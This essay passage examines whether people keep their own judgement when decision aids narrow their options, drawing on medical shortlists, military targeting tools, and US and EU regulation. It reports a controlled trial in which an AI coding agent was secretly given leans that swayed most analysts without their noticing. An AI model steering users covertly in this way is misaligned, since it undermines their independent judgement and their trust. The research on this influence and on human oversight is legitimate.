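When Bajcsy and Fisac wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for systems described by physical quantities such as position and speed. Bajcsy and Fisac prove that their more general filter would work if its monitor and its assumptions about people were correct. But the proof covers only outcomes that the AI classifies as failures. If a chatbot doesn't classify putting metal in a microwave as dangerous, it could tell a child to microwave food in a metal bowl without violating the guarantee.

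## When the judgement is still the human's

People who build or buy decision aids often say that the judgement stays with the user because they make the final choice. Armies say this about software that suggests targets. An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* describes the Israeli army's principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

A final pick can be a formality, though. A doctor who clicks "pneumonia" on a list that contains nothing else has made the pick, and she may not have thought about the patient at all. For the judgement to be hers, at least four conditions seem necessary:

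1. She has a real alternative to the option she picks.
2. She picks it for reasons of her own.
3. She has enough time and information to weigh the options.
4. Nobody has arranged the options so that they lead to one answer.

All four are matters of degree. Meeting them doesn't make the pick correct, since people can exercise their own judgement badly.

### A shortlist of one

With an error allowance of 30%, the shortlist for the breathless patient contained only pneumonia. If the system is strict and nobody can approve an exception, the designer's choice of allowance and the classifier's scores together determine the diagnosis.

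Suppose, however, that the doctor examined the patient before opening the list and had already diagnosed pneumonia. She has then judged the case without being affected by the limit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise, as long as they did it for their own reasons. If Frankfurt was right, she can make a judgement without a real alternative. But her judgement can't change the result, because the record would show pneumonia even if she had diagnosed heart failure. A hospital that wants a doctor to catch the system's mistakes therefore needs to give her an alternative.

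A longer shortlist doesn't guarantee the doctor a real choice. If it has two diagnoses but a scan has already ruled out the second, she still has only one she could defend. A lenient shortlist, which lets her choose a diagnosis that isn't on it, formally gives her more freedom even if it lists only one. How much freedom she has in practice depends on how hard it is to override the list. Typing a sentence of explanation takes little effort, but if her managers question every override, she may go along with a diagnosis she doubts.

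### Reasons that came from a coin flip

It is harder to check whether someone's reasons are their own, because people can give sincere reasons for a choice that something else caused. The AI company Anthropic published a randomised trial of this in October 2026, in a post titled *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) and a longer paper, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

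Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had to decide whether to extend a subsidised advisory service to all its farms or discontinue it, and its board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst received observational data and wrote a report with an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

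The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know the agent had an assigned lean.

They went with the lean 86% of the time on average, where chance would give 50%. The Ukrainian site OBOZ.UA gives the rate for each decision in *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*:

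| Decision | The two options | Analysts who went with the lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or each farm equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of productivity, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% |

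The 86% includes people who would have chosen the same option anyway. If q is the share of decisions that followed the coin, and half of the rest matched it by luck, then

q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.86

which gives q = 72%. (This assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.) In nearly three-quarters of the decisions, then, the analyst would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

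Some analysts took a side before the agent argued for one. They switched sides in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed.

#### The effect on the recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation the agent favoured, but the agent had less influence here. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. The evidence for this effect is weak. *Studio Anthropic*, from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, notes that the effect was significant in the unadjusted analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one (p = 0.069), and that both tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

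But the four earlier leans may have affected the recommendation by changing the numbers behind it. In an invented example, yield per hectare on enrolled farms shows a gain of 5%, while yield per unit of cost across all farms shows a gain of 2%. An analyst applying the board's threshold would probably recommend extending the service based on the first estimate and ending it based on the second, whatever the agent thinks of the recommendation itself. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue from the leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation.

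#### Whose reasons they gave

Afterwards, analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those surveyed rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent had influenced this group about as much as the rest. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The data scientist Stephen Turner concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence.

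The 15% is less damning than it may look, because someone asked to justify a method usually gives the argument for it, not how they came across it. People learn most of their good arguments from others, and TecnoAndroid makes the related objection that following a sound argument isn't the same as giving up one's intellectual autonomy.

The coin flip is the best answer to this objection. If it had gone the other way, the agent would have made an honest case for the other option, and most analysts would have accepted that one too. Their reasons were sound, but they had usually weighed only one side of the question. When both options are equally good, an analyst with no view of her own may lose nothing by this. The harm is easier to see across many analysts. If 20 teams use agents that all favour the same method as strongly as the agent in the trial favoured its option, about 17 teams will choose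 that method, and a reader may mistake this for independent agreement.

As remedies, the researchers suggest that agents give the strongest arguments on both sides or ask for the user's view first, as the Chinese site 凤凰网 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Asking first may not be enough, since analysts in the study who had already taken a side often abandoned it.

#### How far to trust the result

The trial covered one task, and the researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to make them measurable. An ordinary agent's preferences may have less influence. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected people from the effect, but a trial with 50 participants could easily miss a moderate benefit.

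Anthropic also ran the trial on its own product. The main result is unflattering to a company that sells such agents, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain it. A comparison that favours the product needs more caution. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. The agent may therefore not explain these differences.

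### The power to set the menu

An aid can also steer someone through the list of options, without arguing for any of them. Suppose a doctor would rank the five antibiotics for a patient in this order: amoxicillin, ceftriaxone, levofloxacin, doxycycline, azithromycin. A manager who controls a strict list and knows her ranking can get her to prescribe any of them. To get doxycycline, he removes the three drugs above it. In general, he can get her kth choice by removing the k − 1 options she ranks above it.

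She still chooses between two drugs, and may think hard about the choice. She judges that doxycycline is better than azithromycin for this patient, but she hasn't judged that it is better than amoxicillin, and perhaps nobody has.

One way to tell whether someone has arranged a list to get a particular answer is to ask whether they could have written its rule without knowing what the chooser would pick. The 1% ceiling on severe allergic reactions passes this test. De Toni and colleagues' lists fail it, because their method removes answers according to the mistakes an expert tends to make. They designed the lists to help the expert be right more often, so failing the test isn't proof of bad intent, but it does mean that whoever designed the list deserves some of the credit for a correct answer.

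A rule that passes the test is still a value judgement that somebody made before the patient arrived, whether it limits risk or sets how much error to allow in a shortlist.

Defenders of constraints can reply that advice contains value judgements too, and that they are harder to see. If a hospital publishes its ceiling, a doctor can look for cases where it does harm, and a patients' group can argue for 2% instead. The Anthropic trial supports this reply. An analyst could hardly have discovered from one conversation that her agent's lean came from a coin flip. The researchers could measure how much the leans influenced people because they had assigned the leans at random across 50 people.

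This is a good argument for publishing rules, but a weaker one for using constraints. A hospital could also publish the weights behind its advice, for example that it counts one severe reaction as ten failed treatments. And an unannounced constraint may be harder to contest than advice, because advice at least appears on the screen.

Publishing the rule also has limits when a model does the scoring. A doctor can read that the ceiling is 1% and still not know why the model puts this patient's risk at 1.2%. If a patient needs the drug tonight, the doctor needs someone who can approve an exception, because arguing for a better rule at next month's committee meeting will be too late.

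### Tools that nominate targets and tools that rule them out

The claim that the final pick is what matters is hardest to defend in military targeting. Some tools, such as Israel's Gospel, recommend people or places to attack, and a person approves or rejects each one. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, quotes the legal scholar Tal Mimran, who describes Gospel as a "decision-support tool for commanders who may choose to disregard the recommendations". By that description, the commander always has a real alternative, which is not to attack.

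The dispute over another Israeli system, Lavender, is largely about how much time and information people had when they approved targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly checking that the person was a man. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

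Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. If that is correct, commanders made an important judgement before any officer reviewed a name. Lowering the level of confidence needed for a nomination lengthens the list for every officer who reviews it. Those officers may then take as long as they like over each name without considering whether the level was right.

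Speed matters even when reviewers are careful. At 20 seconds each, a reviewer gets through 180 names an hour. Kahn and colleagues report that a twenty-person US Army unit using the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. Much of the work that disappeared was probably gathering and moving data, which software can do without taking over anyone's judgement. But some of those people may also have asked questions about a target that nobody now has time to ask. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement becomes more procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can examine them.

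An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that these systems let armies find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. Even if nobody trusted the machine too much and every approval was careful and lawful, total destruction could still rise because the list of targets was longer.

#### Ruling targets out

Other tools remove targets. Armed forces keep no-strike lists of places such as hospitals and schools, which planners may not attack unless the place loses its legal protection. Errors in the two kinds of tool have different effects. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes. The other 50 people are in danger because the tool named them. If a no-strike list leaves out a hospital, planners know as much about the hospital as they would without the list, although they may wrongly assume that they can attack any place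 not listed.

A no-strike list protects a place only if the people carrying out an attack have it. In 2015 an American aircraft fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but a US military investigation found that the crew had taken off without it.

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building such limits into armed robots. His "ethical governor" would check each lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and allow it only if

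- it violated no prohibition, and
- at least one rule obliged the robot to use force.

Both conditions are necessary, so the robot would hold its fire by default. The governor limits a machine, but the same check could limit a commander's options. Like any filter that acts on sensor data, the check can fail when the robot misreads that data. If the robot mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the rule that protects ambulances won't apply.

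A system that can only rule targets out leaves people to find a reason for each attack, which makes it easier to argue that the judgement to attack was theirs. It also makes it harder to attack thousands of places in a few days, which an army that wants speed will see as a drawback. The army could also object that a strict exclusion might protect an enemy who fires from a listed building, so the system would need a quick way to approve exceptions.

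### Who follows a machine's target identification

Not all experiments on military decisions find the automation bias that critics of nomination tools expect. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. In some rounds they got no suggestion.

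People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey:

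| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |

The researchers conclude that the cadets trusted the advice more appropriately, possibly because of their training. But the public scored 52% during practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical tests adjust for individual differences, but the cadets' lower rate of switching could still partly reflect their skill at recognising aircraft. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between.

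The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser was extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The label looks like a reason to switch, but it couldn't have made the cadets more accurate, because the advice was right or wrong at random under both labels. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

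Other studies found people too unwilling to use a machine's output. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants tended to reject the aid's advice, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage, and explanations reduced this aversion. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that participants in its simulations sometimes ignored an aid's data entirely.

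Rejecting a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The crew's judgement was wrong, though it was more clearly their own than that of someone who approves whatever appears on the screen.

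Governments have mostly responded by asking for better-prepared users. A 2023 declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train personnel to make "context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. In May 2025, a UN expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias. Such measures can help users, but they don't settle who should decide how certain a system must be before it nominates someone.

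### The moral crumple zone

The person who makes the final choice usually gets the blame when it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the human operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. A company or an army may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident, because the operator was the last person to touch the controls.

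Naughton, a newspaper columnist, applies the idea to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of Air France 447 and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The Air France pilots did make serious mistakes, but without the aircraft's usual protections and with a misleading stall warning.

Elish's idea doesn't excuse every operator. American accident investigators found that the Uber driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about the tendency of people who supervise automation to stop paying attention. The company can be blamed for that even though the driver could have put her phone down.

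The conditions for judgement give a rough way to divide responsibility. An officer who had an hour, the underlying intelligence and the freedom to refuse is responsible for approving a bad target. If he had 20 seconds and only a name, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the pace and the level of confidence. If a doctor's strict shortlist omitted the right diagnosis, responsibility lies mainly with the people who chose the error allowance and gave her no way to go outside the list.

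Ordinary records make this hard to see because they tend to show only which option was chosen and who chose it. A hospital or an army could also record which options the system removed, who approved the rule, how long the person had to decide, and whether anyone was available to grant an exception.

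## How the law separates advice from decisions

An aid that only informs people usually faces lighter rules than one that decides, so lawmakers also have to say whether a person or a machine made a decision. American medical regulators look mainly at what the software shows and whether a doctor can check it. Under European data protection law, the answer depends on how far the final decision relies on the machine. Neither approach deals directly with software that removes some options and leaves a person to choose among the rest.

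### When decision software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as one. Its developer may then need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the Act's four criteria. Software escapes the definition only if it meets all of them:

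1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

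Criteria 3 and 4 separate advice from decisions. The FDA reads Criterion 3 as covering software that informs or influences a professional's judgement but does not "replace or direct" it. The phrase "replace or direct" comes from the agency's guidance and does not appear in the Act's criteria. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can argue for a different reading.

### Single answers, risk scores and urgent decisions in 2022

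Under the FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment failed Criterion 3, while software that gave a list of options, even a ranked one, could pass. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, as it thought people were more likely to accept an answer without considering other information if the software gave only one. The consultancy Innolitics has published a transcript of the guidance, *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022).

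Under that reading, a program that showed a doctor only "ceftriaxone" was a device, but one that ranked four antibiotics might not be one. The distinction is plausible, but lists can also mislead people. In the shape-counting experiment by Noorani and colleagues, people often abandoned a correct answer when the AI's list omitted it.

The agency also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so these scores failed Criterion 3. Automation bias is a weaker reason for this rule, because a doctor who sees a 12% chance of a heart attack within ten years still has to decide whether to prescribe a drug. A 95% chance of pneumonia is much closer to an answer if her task is to name the disease.

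Software for urgent decisions failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4 because a user in a hurry has too little time to weigh other information. The National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance* pointed out that the FDA did not define "time-critical", so a developer couldn't be sure that even a list of options would pass. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that other critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions with no basis in the statute.

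### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls that unusual for changes of this size. On 29 January the FDA issued a corrected version that deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions under Criterion 3.

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
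|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails Criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score | Fails Criterion 3 | No general rule; the FDA would leave some long-term scores alone but still regulate short-term ones |
| Urgent decision | Fails Criteria 3 and 4 | Fails Criterion 4 |
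| Automation bias | A reason for the FDA's reading of Criteria 3 and 4 | A reason for its reading of Criterion 4 only |

The change for single recommendations affects only how the FDA says it will enforce the law. Software that makes such recommendations is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the change without an act of Congress.

In its current examples, the FDA would not regulate a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It also still treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript, includes the full list of examples. Several still cite urgency under Criterion 3 as well as Criterion 4, so the revision is not entirely consistent.

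Another example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA presents this as a case with only one appropriate option, but a doctor often has several. For the man with a chest infection, the best drug depended on how the designer weighed severe reactions against failed treatments. The guidance doesn't specify who decides that only one drug is appropriate. If the developer decides, it could justify showing a single drug by a weighting that the doctor never sees.

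The FDA also dropped its statement that a single answer makes automation bias more likely. It gave no new evidence for the change, and the only work it now cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper.

### Predictive tools in health records

Much decision support runs inside electronic health records. A different federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies these systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

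In its 2024 HTI-1 rule, ONC created a category called "predictive decision support interventions". The core of the definition, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), is that the tool supports decisions with algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data". The category covers recommendations and classifications as well as forecasts, so it is wider than the predictive role. A computed shortlist would probably fall into it because its classifier learned from data.

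HTI-1 required developers of certified software to manage the risks of their predictive tools and to give users access to a set of facts about each tool, often called a "model card", that included how the developer had trained and tested it. Developers had lighter duties for tools based on fixed rules, and only if the software actively presented those tools to the user. HIMSS explains that this excluded support that starts an action without the user's knowledge. A hospital that quietly removed a test from the ordering screen might therefore have had nothing to disclose under the rule.

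ONC is now ending these duties through a further rule, HTI-5, published in October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027. It removes the disclosure requirements for both kinds of tool and the risk-management requirements for predictive ones, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). In proposing the change, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements.

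ONC's reason has some merit, since a doctor may never open a model card while seeing a patient, but the hospital that buys the software can read one. The FDA excludes some software from regulation because professionals can review the basis for its recommendations, yet ONC no longer requires certified products to supply much of the information needed for that review. The FDA still recommends such disclosure under Criterion 4, so developers who want to stay outside the device rules have a reason to provide it.

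### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
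- remain aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

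Being aware of automation bias offers only weak protection. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in evaluating a model's output, and they still did worse with flawed advice.

The Act's definition of high risk also separates informing from deciding. In fields such as hiring and credit, a system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence a decision's outcome. It can qualify by improving the result of work that a person has already finished, which could cover some critiquing systems. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption.

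None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

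European data protection authorities have said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee give token approval to every result, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores estimate the chance that someone will repay. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

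The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the applicant's score to her under the rules on automated decisions. She could question the bank, but it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Under the judgment, whether a prediction counts as a decision depends on how strongly someone else relies on it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. The court set no numerical threshold for that reliance. The case was easy to decide because the German court that referred it had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

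In closer cases, how often a person agrees with a score would be a poor test of whether they rely on it. In Dane County's bail experiment, judges usually agreed with the formula even when they hadn't seen the risk score. A better measure is how often the person would have decided differently without the score, but a court can rarely observe that.

### Firing decisions in California

A California law of September 2026 prohibits firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a rule is easy to apply when software dismisses a worker without a manager's involvement, but harder when a manager approves 50 dismissals in ten minutes because the software recommended them.

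An earlier bill, SB 7, addressed that situation. It would have required a human reviewer to examine a system's output and gather other relevant information if an employer relied primarily on that output. The governor vetoed the bill in October 2025.

A ban on decisions by AI alone does not obviously cover software that limits a person's choices. Suppose software picks ten of a company's 200 workers and a manager has to dismiss three of them. AI alone has not decided who loses their job, since the manager may think carefully about all ten. But the software has protected 190 people and put the other ten at much greater risk. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, a court could treat the list of ten as a decision in itself.

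### Can people do the overseeing?

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that most of them wrongly assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He thinks the evidence shows that people mostly can't. The same assumption underlies policies that restrict decisions without a human, those that stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and those that require the human's involvement to be meaningful.

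He argues that this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency can adopt a flawed tool because the law requires a person to catch its mistakes, and then blame that person when they don't. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that their proposed form of oversight works, and let the public review this evidence before they adopt the tool.

Defenders of oversight can cite Dane County, where judges improved on the bail formula by sometimes overruling it. Green could accept this example because it comes from a trial, the kind of evidence he asks for, but he objects that most agencies never run trials.

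Oversight can also let people correct errors that others point out. A rejected loan applicant may be able to show a bank employee that the credit agency has confused her with someone else. The employee then only needs to listen and have the power to correct the mistake. This seems the best reply to Green, but it supports a right to contest a decision more than having someone glance at every output.

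Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires developers to manage risks, check their data and test accuracy, so an overseer should be watching a system that has already passed other tests. Green's objection would still apply if a developer accepted a known fault on the grounds that the overseer would deal with it.

His proposal suits constraints fairly well, because a hospital can examine a limit before using it and does not need each doctor to recognise every dangerous order. But an agency would also have to show that someone can lift the limit when it is wrong.

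### A strict shortlist under these rules

The shortlist for the patient with sudden breathlessness allowed the doctor to choose only pneumonia or heart failure. Under the FDA's guidance, a list of possible diagnoses can meet Criterion 3, but severe breathlessness can be an emergency, so the software would probably fail Criterion 4. It would fail Criterion 1 if the classifier read an X-ray.

Suppose instead that the patient's illness is not urgent and the classifier uses only symptoms and test results. With a larger error allowance, the list contained only pneumonia. The FDA would tolerate a single diagnosis if the alternatives were "highly improbable", but the classifier gave heart failure a probability of 31%. The agency also expects the professional to review, revise and finalise the output, and a doctor can't revise a strict list. One could reasonably conclude that the list directs her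 judgement, even when it contains two diagnoses.

The guidance is less clear about whether the doctor must be able to review diagnoses the software leaves out. Criterion 4 concerns the basis for recommendations, and a blood clot left off the list is not a recommendation. A developer could carefully explain why pneumonia and heart failure are on the list without mentioning the clot.

If the shortlist were a high-risk system in the EU, Article 14 would be a more direct obstacle because it requires that an overseer be able to override the output. The hospital might comply by giving that power to a senior colleague instead of the doctor. It could also argue that letting every doctor choose options outside the list is not "appropriate", citing the photograph study, in which people were more accurate with strict lists than with lenient ones. A regulator would then have to decide whether better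 average accuracy can justify removing the doctor's override, and the Act is unclear on this point.

The SCHUFA judgment is relevant to the patient whose clot is missing from the list. Her doctor cannot depart from the system's output, which goes further than drawing strongly on it. The hospital could argue that nobody makes a decision about the patient until the doctor chooses a diagnosis. If a court disagreed, the hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that served a substantial public interest, because the system uses health data.

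### A hard stop under these rules

The near-hard stop in Philadelphia blocked orders that combined warfarin with an antibiotic. The FDA lists warnings about drug interactions and duplicate tests among the software it does not regulate, but in all its examples the software notifies or advises the professional rather than blocking an order. A developer could argue that a doctor facing a stop still uses her own judgement because she can choose any other drug. The FDA could reply that the stop directs her not to choose this one.

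The stop could easily meet the main requirement of Criterion 4, since one sentence on the screen can explain the interaction. That explanation would not have helped the four patients in Philadelphia whose treatment was delayed, because their doctors would still have needed to phone a pharmacist even if they understood the reason for the block. The FDA's criteria cover whether doctors can review a rule, not whether they can get past it quickly.

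Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, probably wouldn't apply to a fixed rule that blocks a drug, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A learned model that only suggests a drug could therefore face oversight duties that the fixed rule would not.

Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction, and a three-day wait for an urgent antibiotic could count as a significant effect. But a block that a phone call can lift may not count as a decision, or may count as one only if nobody calls. On the second reading, a hospital couldn't tell which blocked orders the article covered until it was too late to help the patient.
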